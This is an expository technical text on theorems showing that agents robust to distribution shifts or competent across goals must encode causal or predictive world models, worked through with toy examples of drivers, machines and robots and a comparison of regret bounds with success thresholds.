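The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. With the journey times used earlier (20 minutes on a dry track, 40 on a muddy one and 25 on the road), the road is 15 minutes faster if the track is muddy and 5 minutes slower if it is dry. In units of five minutes, taking the road is a gain of 3 or a loss of 1.

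Suppose the driver learns that someone will flood the track with probability q and otherwise keep it dry. The road's average advantage is

3q − (1 − q),

which is zero at q = 1/4. An optimal driver switches from the track to the road at a mixture of 1/4 flooding and 3/4 dryness. An observer who sees only where the switch happens can calculate that the two advantages are in the ratio 3 to 1.

In this case the observer could have got the ratio from the journey times. The method becomes useful when one of the two shifts has an unknown effect. Suppose someone can make it rain, and rain makes the track muddy with an unknown probability m. The road's average advantage when it rains is 15m − 5(1 − m), or 20m − 5 minutes. The observer mixes rain, with probability q, with the shift that keeps the track dry, where the road loses by 5. The driver switches when

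q(20m − 5) = 5(1 − q), and therefore m = 1/(4q).

If the switch comes at q = 0.3125, rain makes the track muddy with probability 0.8.

The same method works for other shifts. If the road is already the worse choice under the shift of interest, the observer mixes in flooding instead, so that there is still a switch to find.

| Shift of interest | Known shift in the mixture | Share of the first shift at the switch | Road's advantage under the first shift | Probability of mud |
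|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Dry track | 0.31 | 11 minutes | 0.80 |
| No rain | Flooded track | 0.79 | −4 minutes | 0.05 |
| Ordinary weather | Dry track | 0.59 | 3.5 minutes | 0.425 |

The first two rows show that rain causes mud, because forcing it to rain changes the probability of mud. The third row lets the observer work out how often it rains without looking at the sky or the track. If it rains with probability r, the track is muddy with probability 0.8r + 0.05(1 − r), which equals 0.425 when r = 0.5.

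With more variables, the proof works backwards from the utility, first recovering the probabilities of its direct causes, then those of their causes, and so on. At each stage, interventions fix every variable outside the chain that leads to the utility. If the variable of interest has more than two values, an intervention keeps one value and merges the others into one. Each switch point then gives one equation with one unknown.

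Some shifts don't test the driver's knowledge of the environment. A driver who knows that the track will be flooded with probability 0.4 needs to know only the journey times. Knowledge of causes matters when a shift changes one variable and that change affects others, as when it rains and nobody controls how much mud there is. The premise must therefore include shifts to variables that are several causal steps away from the utility.

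The "almost all" condition comes from the same equations. An unknown probability drops out of its equation only if some polynomial in the environment's probabilities and utilities is exactly zero, which almost never happens in a randomly drawn environment. The polynomial is zero in the earlier exception, where one variable affects only the spread of another, because the average stays at exactly zero.

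Richens and Everitt suggest using the method on diseases that doctors can treat but can't observe directly. Suppose a doctor decides whether to prescribe painkillers, and the drugs' benefit depends on which of two hidden diseases a patient has. Researchers could cure one disease in part of the population and see how the doctor's prescriptions change. From enough such changes they could work out how common each disease is and whether one causes the other. If the doctor found each new prescription rule by trial and error, the complete set of rules would contain causal information the doctor didn't have beforehand.

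Like the theorem about goals, this one concerns the information in the policy. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, but the driver might store the switch points 0.31, 0.79 and 0.59 and never represent rain as a cause of anything.

### How regret blurs the switch

If it rains with probability q and the track is dry otherwise, the road's average advantage is 11q − 5(1 − q), or 16q − 5 minutes, which is zero at q = 0.3125. A driver who may lose up to one minute on average must take the track if this advantage is below −1 (q < 0.25) and the road if it is above 1 (q > 0.375). Either route is acceptable between those values, so the driver doesn't have to switch at exactly 0.3125.

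Richens and Everitt's general formula gives the same range. If q* is the optimal switch point and Δ₀ is the difference in utility between the two actions under the known shift, the switch can fall anywhere between

q*(1 − δ/Δ₀) and q*(1 + δ/Δ₀).

Here Δ₀ is 5 minutes and δ is 1 minute, so the switch can move by 20% in either direction.

The observer's estimate of m is 1/(4q), which could now be anything from 0.67 to 1. If the driver's regret is at most 0.1 minutes, the estimate is between 0.78 and 0.82. In general, the error in each probability grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

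Regret also keeps the observer from detecting weak causes. Suppose the observer estimates the probability of mud as 0.45 with rain and 0.40 without. If the driver's regret may be as high as one minute, the true values could be from 0.36 to 0.54 with rain and from 0.32 to 0.48 without. These ranges overlap, so rain may have no effect, and Richens and Everitt's procedure leaves out the arrow. The graph it produces can lack weak links but contains no false ones. In their simulations, the procedure usually still recovered the direction of a causal link when the regret bound was fairly loose.

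Once δ reaches 5 minutes, the driver's choices need not reveal anything. A driver who always takes the road never loses more than 5 minutes under any shift, so this constant policy satisfies the regret bound. In the theorem about goals, longer goals could make up for a high failure rate, but that isn't possible here because the driver makes only one decision. The regret bound is informative only if it is smaller than the maximum loss of the best constant policy.

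An agent might stay within 10% of the best achievable score after every change only because the changes hardly affect which action is best. Its robustness would then be little evidence of what it knows. To rule this out, an evaluator would need to show that every policy that ignores the changes fails to stay within that 10%. This comparison is easy to make for a driver but harder for a complicated task.

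### When the choice changes the environment

The driver's choice of route doesn't affect the probability of mud, so the equation for each switch point has a single unknown. But most robots and game players change their environments by acting. Causal theorists call such tasks mediated, because part of an action's effect on the utility passes through other variables.

Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to mediated tasks, because they thought the assumption excluding such tasks mainly simplified the proofs. A small example suggests that it does more than simplify them. Suppose a van driver has to use the track and chooses between a heavy and a light load. The heavy load earns 10 if the track stays firm and 2 if it turns to mud. The light load earns 6 on firm track and 4 on mud. The load may churn up the track, so the probability of mud can differ between the two loads.

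In one possible environment, mud has probability 0.5 under a heavy load and 0.2 under a light one. In another it has probability 0.6 under either, so the load has no effect on the track. The average earnings are:

| Environment | Heavy load | Light load | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load affects the track | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Load has no effect | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

The difference is 0.4 in both environments. It is also equal in both if an intervention fixes the track as firm (4), fixes it as muddy (−2) or swaps firm and muddy (1.6). These are all the local interventions on a variable with two values, so the differences are equal under every mixture of them too. The same choices are therefore optimal in both environments under every shift. An observer can't tell from these choices whether the load affects the track, and a driver can choose optimally without knowing. Many other pairs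 of probabilities give the same difference, so the result doesn't depend on finely tuned probabilities.

A theorem that recovers the whole causal model in mediated tasks must therefore use more than these shifts, or assume some causal knowledge in advance. Knowing one of the two probabilities would be enough here. If the observer already knew that a light load makes mud with probability 0.2, the difference of 0.4 would imply a probability of 0.6 for a heavy load. A shift that made every load wear the track like a light one would also help, because the choice of load would then no longer affect the mud.

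Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, drop the assumption that the agent's choice does not affect the environment. They prove that an agent must still learn its environment's causal model to cope with distribution shifts in these mediated tasks. A typical example is an industrial robot that uses tools, moves around and transforms products. Their algorithm, like Richens and Everitt's, obtains causal knowledge by querying the optimal policy under different shifts, but it can also use causal knowledge that the observer already has.

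Ceriscioli and Mohan report that the algorithm works in mediated tasks with one agent and in environments with several, where each agent's actions are part of the others' environment. They identify conditions under which a single robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model, from which an observer can then derive optimal policies for the other agents. They also apply their results to partially observable Markov decision processes, in which an agent makes a series of decisions and sees only part of the state. However, their algorithm relies on optimal policies, and the van example is a reason to check the list of shifts before applying the conclusion to a particular agent.

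Ceriscioli sees a practical use in this. In AIhub's *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), he proposes learning causal models from adaptable agents as well as from the usual data about the system itself. A later paper, *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), instead starts from a causal model and derives a policy. It shows that an agent unsure which shift has occurred can plan with a joint belief about the state and the shift. The expected value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods for partially observed environments rely on.

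### New environments and new goals

An agent can be competent at every goal in one environment and still not know enough to cope with changes to it. Richens and colleagues show this with a state of two variables, one of which causes the other within the same time step. For example, pressing green on the two-button machine might leave the motor hot and jammed with probability 0.4, cool and free with probability 0.4, and in each of the other two combinations with probability 0.1.

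These four numbers are enough to plan for any goal that involves heat and jams, but they don't show which causes the other. Heat might cause jams, with the motor jamming 80% of the time when hot and 20% when cool. Or jams might cause heat, with the motor overheating 80% of the time when jammed and 20% when free. Both accounts produce the same transition probabilities, so the same policies are optimal for every goal.

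Whether heat causes jams or jams cause heat matters once someone installs a fan that always keeps the motor cool. Suppose red jams the motor 35% of the time whatever the temperature. With the fan running, green jams it 20% of the time if heat causes jams, but still 50% of the time if jams cause heat. An operator who wants to avoid jams should therefore press green in the first case and red in the second. Choosing correctly in the new environment requires causal knowledge that no goal in the old environment required.

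The transition probabilities contain some causal information, because they give the effects of pressing each button, but they leave out causal relations between variables that change at the same moment. Richens and Everitt point out that data from an undisturbed system often fit more than one causal graph, and no training method can guarantee good performance after every shift if its data don't determine the graph. An operator could watch the original machine for years without learning what the fan would do. One experiment with the fan would show them, as would some prior knowledge about motors.

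Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. The 2024 theorems support this for tasks in which the agent's choice doesn't affect the environment. Optimal choices for one utility under all the shifts determine the causal model, which in turn determines the optimal choices for every other utility.

The van driver example shows that the ranking can fail when actions do affect the environment. The driver can choose optimally under every shift to the track without knowing how likely each load is to cause mud, but competence at many goals requires that knowledge. If the track recovers between trips, a probe goal about the number of muddy days in 50 trips with a heavy load would distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.6. With this list of shifts, each kind of competence can require knowledge that the other doesn't.

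## Goals the agent cannot fully observe

So far, the operator of the two-button machine has been able to see whether the machine is running before each press. Richens and colleagues proved their theorem only for fully observed environments like this one. They left open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible without seeing them.

A partially observed environment has states, actions and transition probabilities as before, plus a probability Ω(o | s) of each observation o in each state s. For example, a sensor might usually show the machine's true condition and otherwise report an error. The policy now chooses each action based on the history of observations and actions.

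A goal can be a condition on the true state, such as "Have the machine running at the next step", or on an observation, such as "Have the sensor show 'running' at the next step". The operator may be unable to check the true state.

### A blindfolded operator

Cifuentes keeps the goals defined over true states. His Theorem 3 shows that an observer can still recover every transition probability from a competent policy. The error bound is the one he proved for randomised policies, which holds only when the failure rate is below one half. For 50 trials, a restart probability of 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound is 0.12, compared with 0.07 for the deterministic policies of the original theorem.

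The original proof relies on a policy that keeps returning to the tested state, and an agent that can't tell states apart may be unable to follow it. Cifuentes gives an example with three states, the first two of which look identical to the agent. Getting from the first state to the third takes action a and then action b. A deterministic policy with no memory never reaches the third state because it takes the same action in the first two, whereas a policy that picks its actions at random reaches it with probability 1.

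Random movement is also good enough for the probe goals. Suppose a blindfolded operator is given the earlier bet on how many of 50 green presses restart a stopped machine. After the first press, the operator presses buttons at random, while someone who can see the machine counts the green presses made while it is stopped. The count eventually reaches 50, and each counted press restarts the machine with probability 0.3, whatever the operator knows. The number of restarts therefore has the same binomial distribution as before, and no policy could improve on it after the first press, even if the operator could see.

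The observation probabilities disappear from the algebra because a random policy ignores what it observes, so the probabilities of all possible observation sequences add up to 1. The rest of the argument is the same as in the fully observed case.

On these goals, it makes no difference whether we compare the blindfolded operator with the best blindfolded policy or the best sighted one, but on other goals it matters. Suppose the goal is to press red whenever the machine is running and green whenever it is stopped, for ten presses in a row. A sighted operator always succeeds. On the first machine in the earlier table, starting from "running", a blindfolded operator does best by pressing red every time, which succeeds with probability 0.8⁹, or 13%. A premise that used the sighted optimum as its standard would therefore exclude every blindfolded operator, just as the informed standard excluded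 every robot that wasn't told which building it was in.

### What an agent that sees nothing can contain

Theorem 3 holds even if every state produces the same observation. A competent agent in such an environment never finds out where it is or whether it has achieved its goal, yet its choices reveal all the transition probabilities. Cifuentes finds this somewhat counterintuitive and offers three explanations. First, each probe goal depends on a single transition probability, and the agent only has to work out which alternative is more likely when it moves at random. Second, the goals refer to true states, so an optimal agent must know the true probabilities even if it can't see the states. Third, the goals don't penalize slowness, so random movement is optimal.

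A blind operator couldn't learn by pressing buttons that green restarts the machine 30% of the time, because its observations would be the same whatever the probability was. The information has to come from someone who can see the machine, such as a designer who writes the number into the policy or a trainer who reports after each attempt whether it succeeded. The theorem allows either, since its premise puts no condition on how the policy became competent. In this setting, then, "contains a world model" can't mean that the agent worked out from its own observations how the environment behaves.

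The blind operator is also a counterexample to the common view that competent behaviour requires an internal belief over possible states, updated as observations arrive. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues for this view on the grounds that the true state is generally hidden. After its first press, the blind operator has no such belief, yet it is still optimal on every probe goal. The view is more plausible for goals like the ten-press one, where the right action depends on the current state. For these goals, an operator with an unreliable sensor would do better by tracking how likely the machine is to be running.

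### Adding a deadline

A sighted operator can get through the 50 trials faster than a blind one. Red stops a running machine more often than green does, so the sighted operator presses red while the machine is running and green once it has stopped. On the first machine in the table, this strategy takes about 125 presses on average. A blind operator who always presses green needs about 200, and one who presses at random needs about 400. Without a deadline, all three have the same chance of success. With a limit of 150 presses, only the sighted operator would usually complete the trials.

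A deadline can also mislead the observer, because the first press is no longer just a signal. Suppose the machine is running and the goal has only one trial:

- press green now, and then have a green press on a stopped machine fail to restart it; or
- press red now, and then have a green press on a stopped machine restart it.

Without a deadline, an observer can tell from the operator's first press whether the restart probability P is above or below one half. Now suppose that the trial must take place on the next press. The machine has to stop first, which happens with probability 0.1 after green and 0.2 after red. Pressing green therefore succeeds with probability 0.1(1 − P) and pressing red with probability 0.2P, so an optimal operator presses red whenever P is above 1/3. If P is 0.4, the operator presses red, and an observer using the original procedure wrongly concludes that P is above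 one half. To correct the mistake, the observer would need to know how often each button stops the machine, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

A better procedure might solve for all the probabilities together. But if every goal has the same fixed deadline, no policy can achieve a goal that requires more trials than the deadline allows. Such goals add no information, so the observer can't make the error as small as they like.

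### Goals stated over observations

The other way to remove the oddity is to state goals in terms the agent can check. Cifuentes points out that the conclusion then fails completely in an environment where nothing is observable. Suppose the operator sees only a screen that is always grey. It can achieve "press green and then see a grey screen" just by pressing green, and it can never achieve "see a white screen". Whether it achieves a goal depends only on which buttons it presses, so the same policy is optimal whether green restarts the machine 30% or 90% of the time. The transition probabilities therefore cannot be inferred from the policy.

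Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases, but some will remain unrecoverable. Suppose a lamp is lit while a machine runs and dark while it is stopped, and a stopped machine may be cold or jammed. If each button has the same chance of restarting a cold machine as a jammed one, the chance that a cold machine becomes jammed never affects the lamp. A probe goal about the true states would reveal that chance, but no goal about the lamp can. The general reason, which Nayebi gives, is that different hidden dynamics can produce identical observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth.

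An observer might still be able to recover the observation dynamics, the probability of each future observation given the history and future actions. Some researchers describe the environment itself this way. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024), for instance, assumes the states are unknown and treats a partially observed environment as a black box with inputs and outputs.

### Repeating a history

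Observation dynamics are harder to test than transition probabilities. Suppose the lamp shows the machine's condition correctly only 90% of the time. If the history so far makes it 90% likely that the machine is stopped, the probability that the lamp is lit after a green press is 0.39. If the history makes it 50% likely, the probability is 0.58. The lamp may be dark before the press in both cases. A probe goal needs repetitions of the same trial, and 50 green presses made while the lamp is dark don't provide them. Exact repetition would require the same history before each press, but the history grows with every step of a single unbroken run.

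*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) assumes that the environment can be restarted. (POMDPs are partially observable Markov decision processes.) After each reset, the agent can recreate an earlier history and probe the environment again from the same point. The paper shows that any agent that is optimal on a sufficiently rich class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of the environment's observation dynamics. This conclusion is weaker than Theorem 3's because it doesn't include the hidden transition probabilities, but the goals no longer give a blind agent credit for things it can't see.

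Recreating a history exactly can take a very long time. If each observation has two equally likely outcomes, a particular sequence of 20 turns up about once in a million episodes, even when the agent repeats the same actions. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that lead to approximately the same belief about the hidden state. They report that this adds only a small, bounded error and reduces the number of samples exponentially. This trade can be worthwhile. In the lamp example, using a history that makes the machine 88% likely to be stopped, instead of 90%, changes the probability of a lit lamp by only 0.01. No full version of the paper seems to be public, and the abstract in the conference listing doesn't include an error formula or define the class of goals.

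Nayebi avoids repetition by using lotteries. His goals are bets on tests, where a test is a fixed sequence of actions together with an event in the resulting observations. A simple bet on whether the lamp will be lit shows only which outcome is more likely. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, in which the same bets are optimal on every test although some of the probabilities differ. An observer can estimate the probability itself if the agent also chooses between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Suppose the operator gets ten such choices, with winning chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If the lamp will be lit with probability 0.39, an optimal operator prefers betting on the lamp to the four worst tickets, and the observer estimates the probability as 0.4.

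This works for any single history, but the observer has to repeat the questions for every history and test of interest. To recover a compact rule that covers all histories, Nayebi assumes that a finite set of test probabilities determines the others by linear equations. He expects this assumption to hold in restricted settings that can be reset.

The random presser needs no memory, but goals over observations can also support a conclusion about memory. In the two lookalike buildings, suppose a sign at the entrance names the engineer's door with 90% reliability. Inside, the robot must bet on whether it will see the engineer when it opens the left door. If its memory is the same after either sign, it must bet with the same probabilities in both cases, and its failure rate averages 0.44 across the two signs whatever those probabilities are. A robot with a lower average must have kept some trace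 of the sign. Nayebi proves the general result that an agent with low regret must have different memory states for histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

### Who judges success

Nayebi describes Theorem 3 as a result for "fully observed goals". The agent doesn't observe them, so the description is accurate only for whoever judges the agent's success. In a simulation, the judge can read the true state directly, and so can score the agent on conditions the agent never sees. With physical equipment, the judge also has to rely on sensors, which may differ from the agent's.

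The judge may even see less than the agent. Suppose the operator can tell a cold machine from a jammed one, but a manager scores the operator by the lamp alone. If cold and jammed machines respond to the buttons in the same way, the operator can get a perfect score while ignoring the difference. We then can't infer from a perfect score whether the operator knows how machines become jammed, even though the operator has watched it happen. An observer's inferences depend on which distinctions affect the score, and the judge's instruments limit those distinctions. A premise must therefore specify what both the agent and the judge observe.

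## Regret bounds and success thresholds

Once a judge can tell whether an attempt succeeded, the premise still needs a pass mark. Let B be the highest probability of success that any policy could achieve on a goal. There are three common ways to set the probability that a policy must reach:

- at least (1 − δ) × B, the multiplicative regret bound that Richens and colleagues use;
- at least B − δ, an additive regret bound;
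- at least θ, a fixed success threshold, which makes no reference to B.

The table applies them to three goals. The values of B are roughly the maintenance robot's best chances of completing repairs that take one step, six or seven steps, and 30 steps, if each step succeeds 90% of the time.

| Best achievable | Multiplicative, δ = 0.1 | Additive, δ = 0.05 | Threshold, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
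| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.036 | No requirement | Impossible |

The two regret bounds agree on the middle goal. On the hardest goal, the additive bound lets the robot stand still, because a success rate of zero is within 0.05 of the best possible rate. No policy meets the threshold on that goal, so a theorem that applied it there would be vacuous. On the easiest goal the threshold is lax, since the robot can fail half of its one-step repairs and still meet it. Only the multiplicative bound both requires some success and can be met on all three goals.

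That advantage depends on a natural zero, which probabilities have and utilities often lack. The driver's utility was minus the journey time, so the best choice might be worth −25. Ninety per cent of −25 is −22.5, which is higher than any choice can achieve. Richens and Everitt use an additive bound, which avoids this problem but depends on the unit and on how much is at stake. In their simulations they divide the regret by the difference in expected utility between the two decisions. The result doesn't change if the zero moves or the unit changes from minutes to seconds.

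### What a threshold implies about a bet

A fixed threshold can still support a conclusion about the environment if the goals suit it. For example, in the probe goals for the two-button machine, pressing green is a bet on at most k restarts in 50 trials, and pressing red is a bet on more than k. Let F be the chance of at most k restarts, so the chance of more than k is 1 − F.

A deterministic operator who presses green succeeds with probability at most F. If this operator meets the threshold θ, F is at least θ. Likewise, if an operator who presses red meets the threshold, 1 − F is at least θ.

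Suppose green restarts the machine with probability P = 0.3 and the threshold is 0.25. The operator must press red at every k up to 12, where F is at most 0.22, and green at every k from 17 up, where 1 − F is at most 0.22. Either button meets the threshold for k from 13 to 16. The operator therefore switches to green between k = 13 and k = 17, and the observer's estimate of P lies between 0.26 and 0.34.

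For any number of trials N, the argument of Richens and colleagues carries over with one substitution. Their regret bound implied that the chosen alternative had a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and θ now takes the place of that fraction. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality then gives

|k*/N − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P)(1 − θ) / (Nθ) ),

where k* is the number at which the operator switches to green. A threshold of 0.25 reveals as much as a failure rate of two thirds. Even a threshold of 0.01 is enough if the goals are long: with 5,000 trials, the error for P = 0.3 is at most 0.065.

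The two standards lead to the same inference but require different success rates from the operator after the first press. A failure rate of 0.2 corresponds to a threshold of 0.444. If the better alternative is almost certain, the regret bound requires the operator to succeed nearly 80% of the time, while the threshold requires only 44%.

A deterministic operator can meet a threshold of exactly one half only by choosing the more likely alternative every time. The threshold is always attainable, because F and 1 − F can't both be below one half. The premise therefore rules out no value of P in advance, and everything the observer learns comes from the operator's choices.

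Higher thresholds soon become unattainable. At k = 14 the better alternative has a probability of 0.553, so no operator can reach 0.6. Longer goals lower the highest attainable threshold further, because F then rises in smaller steps and passes closer to one half. With 5,000 trials, even the best operator succeeds less than 51% of the time for some k.

### An operator who tosses a coin

So far the operator has always given the same answer to the same goal, but many trained policies don't. Nayebi points out that many training methods, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation, work with policies that choose actions at random according to learned probabilities.

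Suppose an operator tosses a fair coin to choose the first button, then presses buttons at random until the 50 trials are over. The probability of success is

½F + ½(1 − F) = ½,

whatever the values of k and P. This operator meets every threshold up to one half on every probe goal, on a machine that restarts 30% of the time and on one that restarts 90% of the time. Its policy is the same on both, so it reveals nothing about either.

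A higher threshold would exclude the coin-tossing agent, but it would also exclude every other agent once the goals were long enough to give a precise estimate. If policies may randomise, no fixed threshold on the full set of probe goals is enough to recover a world model.

A regret bound can separate the coin-tosser from a competent operator because it takes account of how lopsided each bet is. Nayebi shows that the failure rate on a single choice between two alternatives equals

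w × (difference between their chances) / (larger chance),

where w is the probability of choosing the worse one. The coin-tosser has w = ½. At k = 15 the alternatives have chances of 0.57 and 0.43, and its failure rate is only 0.12. At k = 10 the chances are 0.08 and 0.92, and the failure rate is 0.46. It reaches exactly one half at k = 50, where "at most 50 restarts in 50 trials" is certain to come true. The coin-tosser therefore satisfies a regret bound of δ = ½ on every probe goal, but fails any stricter bound.

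### Why the failure rate must be below one half

Cifuentes proves that randomised policies do reveal the environment if their failure rate is below one half. The premise of his Theorem 2 is that a policy meets the multiplicative bound on goals of depth up to 2N + 1, which is enough for N trials. The observer can then estimate each transition probability with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

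A single press from a randomised policy may be a fluke, so the proof works with the probabilities of pressing each button. Suppose the first alternative is the likelier one, with F = ½ + ε. For the policy to stay within its failure rate, it must press green with a probability of at least

1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε).

As the bet becomes more lopsided, ε grows and the policy must press green more often. It must press green more than half the time when ε exceeds δ/(2(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.2 this threshold is 0.125, so the policy must favour green whenever F is above 0.625 and red whenever F is below 0.375.

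On the machine with P = 0.3 and 50 trials, the policy must favour red up to k = 13 and green from k = 16. It can favour either colour at 14 and 15. The observer takes the largest k at which red is at least as likely as green, which gives an estimate of 0.26, 0.28 or 0.30. The general formula must cover every case, so it guarantees only an error below 0.13.

The most lopsided bet possible is a certainty, where ε = 0.5. If δ is 0.5, the required ε is also 0.5, so no bet can force the policy to prefer the likelier alternative. L is then infinite, and extra trials don't help. If δ is just below 0.5, nearly certain bets still force a preference, and longer goals include more of them. With δ = 0.49, the formula allows an error of 0.25 after 50 trials but only 0.019 after 5,000.

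In Nayebi's method, the observer estimates P by adding up the probabilities of pressing red for each k from 0 to 50, subtracting one half and dividing by 50. The observer doesn't need to work out which button the policy favours. An optimal operator presses red 15 times, at k = 0 to 14, which gives an estimate of 0.29. The coin-tosser's probabilities add up to 25.5, so the estimate is 0.5 on every machine.

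Cifuentes says that his theorem needs the limit of one half only because the proof relies on two-way bets. But no set of goals can remove the limit, even if the goals have more alternatives. For any two machines A and B with the same states and buttons, a policy could toss a coin once, at the start, then follow the best policy for A if it lands heads and the best policy for B if it lands tails. On either machine, it follows the right policy half the time, so its failure rate is at most one half on every goal. Pressing green might restart A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time, and an observer who knew only that the policy met the bound still couldn't tell which machine it was running on.

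A deterministic policy can't use this trick on a probe goal, because it has to make its first press before any chance event that it could use to randomise its choice. The original theorem therefore holds for any failure rate below 1.

Cifuentes finds it natural that randomised policies reveal less, comparing them with randomised algorithms, which often require less understanding of a problem than deterministic ones do. For example, the randomised Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers relies on simpler mathematics than the deterministic AKS algorithm. The comparison is loose because repeating the Miller–Rabin test makes errors as rare as one likes, whereas the coin-tosser loses half of its bets even when one alternative is certain.

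### Additive bounds and distant rewards

A similar limit of one half appears under an additive standard in work by Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* They consider an agent that has to do well in several environments without being told which one it is in. Two of the environments lead it to the same state but require different actions there. The paper proves that the agent's memory on reaching that state must differ between the two environments, provided that its shortfall in each is less than

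½ × ρ × γ^T × Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value between a right and a wrong action, and ρ is the lowest probability with which a near-optimal policy reaches the state. The discount factor γ reduces a reward's value with each step of delay, and T is the latest step at which the agent reaches the state.

In the two lookalike buildings, suppose a reliable sign at the entrance shows which door is the engineer's. The right door is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot reaches the doors after ten steps with probability 0.8, and γ is 0.95, the limit is 0.24. A robot that has forgotten the sign can't do better in both buildings than choosing a door by coin toss, which loses half of the value at stake, or 0.24. The limit therefore can't be higher in this example.

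The further the robot's shortfall is below the limit, the more reliably someone could identify the building from its memory. If the shortfall is at most 0.12 in each building, and the two buildings are equally likely, someone who could see only the robot's memory at the doors could name the building correctly about 75% of the time.

If the doors are 100 steps away, the limit drops to 0.0024. An agent that may fall short by 0.05 could then forget the sign, or never go to the doors at all, since the whole reward is worth less than 0.01 at the start. An additive bound of a fixed size therefore cannot show whether an agent has memory when rewards are this distant or unlikely. A multiplicative bound scales with the available value, so it would still require the robot to find the engineer in the same task.

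Yamin and colleagues measure the shortfall against the best policy for each environment separately. Their theorem therefore would not apply to any robot without the sign, just as no robot could meet the informed standard discussed earlier.

### Goals that almost always fail

The two-alternative goals that Cifuentes proposed have the same weakness in a more extreme form. In a bet between r restarts in a row and s failures in a row, the best achievable probability of success is the larger of P^r and (1 − P)^s, which tends to zero as both runs get longer. Precise estimates need long runs, and once the runs are long enough, no policy can meet a fixed threshold above zero.

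With P = 0.3 and a threshold of only 0.01, at least one alternative must be a run of at most 3 restarts or at most 12 failures. An additive bound of 0.05 stops constraining the operator even sooner, once the runs reach 3 restarts and 9 failures. Both alternatives then have a probability below 0.05, so an operator who never succeeds still meets the bound.

The multiplicative bound still works, but it then depends on tiny differences in the probability of success. In the earlier bet between 14 restarts and 50 failures, an operator who chooses the failures has a failure rate of at least 0.62, so a bound of 0.2 rules out that choice, even though the mistake loses only three successes in every 100 million attempts. The additive bound does not constrain behaviour on such goals, which is a flaw in a theorem about world models but may be sensible in a measure of useful competence.

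### Checking the pass mark

Published evaluations of AI systems often use fixed thresholds, such as success on half of all attempts. A judge can check a threshold by running the policy many times and counting its successes. To check a regret bound, the judge also needs to know the best achievable success rate. An operator who succeeds 60% of the time at k = 20 has a failure rate of 0.37, but calculating this requires knowing that 95% was possible. The 95% figure depends on P, which is what the observer hoped to learn from the policy.

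Lu and colleagues, whose check also needs this probability, suggest estimating it from a simulator, from logged data or from targeted experiments.

A judge can sometimes bound a policy's failure rate, measured against the best possible policy, without knowing the exact optimum. Since no policy succeeds more than 100% of the time, one that succeeds 80% of the time has a failure rate of at most 0.2. This bound is useful for easy goals but too loose for hard ones. If the best possible policy succeeds only 4% of the time, a judge using this method could conclude only that its failure rate is at most 0.96.

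Comparing the policy with the best known alternative is riskier, because it can make regret look too small. If the best known policy succeeds 60% of the time, one that succeeds 57% of the time seems to have a failure rate of 0.05. If an optimal policy would succeed 90% of the time, the failure rate is 0.37.

For deterministic policies, the original probe goals avoid this problem because the judge can set a threshold slightly below one half, say 0.4, without knowing anything about P. A few hundred runs of each goal would usually be enough to confirm that an optimal operator passes. Those runs would also include thousands of green presses on a stopped machine, so the judge could estimate P more directly by counting the restarts. The test is therefore a poor way to learn about the machine, but it is useful for showing that the operator's choices carry the same information.

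A success threshold also doesn't adjust when the environment gets harder. The robot's three-step repair succeeds with probability 0.729 at best. If wear lowers the reliability of each step from 0.9 to 0.7, the best achievable probability falls to 0.343. Even a robot that acts optimally would then miss a threshold of one half, although its failure rate, measured relative to the best achievable probability, would still be zero.

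The opposite mistake is to credit a policy with information that came from the test. The train described earlier can only "go forward", so its zero regret reveals nothing about the line. But if the observer is told that the train gets through ten stations without stalling at least 90% of the time, the chance of stalling must be at most 10% at any one station and at most about 1% on average. This information comes from the judge's count of successes, and a train with one possible action can't have learned it. A threshold avoids this confusion only if some policy could meet it in every environment the observer considers possible, as with a threshold of one half or less on the probe goals.

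## Worst-case and averaged competence

A pass mark applies to one task at a time, so a premise about many tasks must also specify how to combine the results. A policy might have to stay within the allowed failure rate on every task, or only on average over tasks drawn from some distribution. A policy that meets the first standard also meets the second under any distribution. The second standard is weaker, because a policy with an average failure rate of 0.01 over 100 equally weighted tasks may still fail completely at one of them. In general, an average failure rate of ε over M equally weighted tasks guarantees only that the failure rate on any single task is at most Mε.

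A judge could also let an adversary pick the task after studying the policy. An adversary with unlimited skill always finds the policy's worst task, so passing this test means meeting the standard on every task. Real adversaries miss some failures, so a search that finds none doesn't prove a worst-case claim, although a single failure refutes it. Random sampling is even worse at finding rare failures. For example, Go programs that beat almost every ordinary opponent can still lose to programs trained to exploit them.

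### Maximin and minimax regret

The worst task might be the one with the lowest payoff or the one with the largest regret. Abraham Wald's maximin rule chooses the option whose lowest payoff is highest. Savage's minimax regret rule, from 1951, instead chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose the maintenance robot doesn't know whether a machine is new, worn or seized, and has to choose between repairing it and finding an engineer. The first three columns give the chance that the machine ends up working.

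| Policy | New | Worn | Seized | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Find an engineer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

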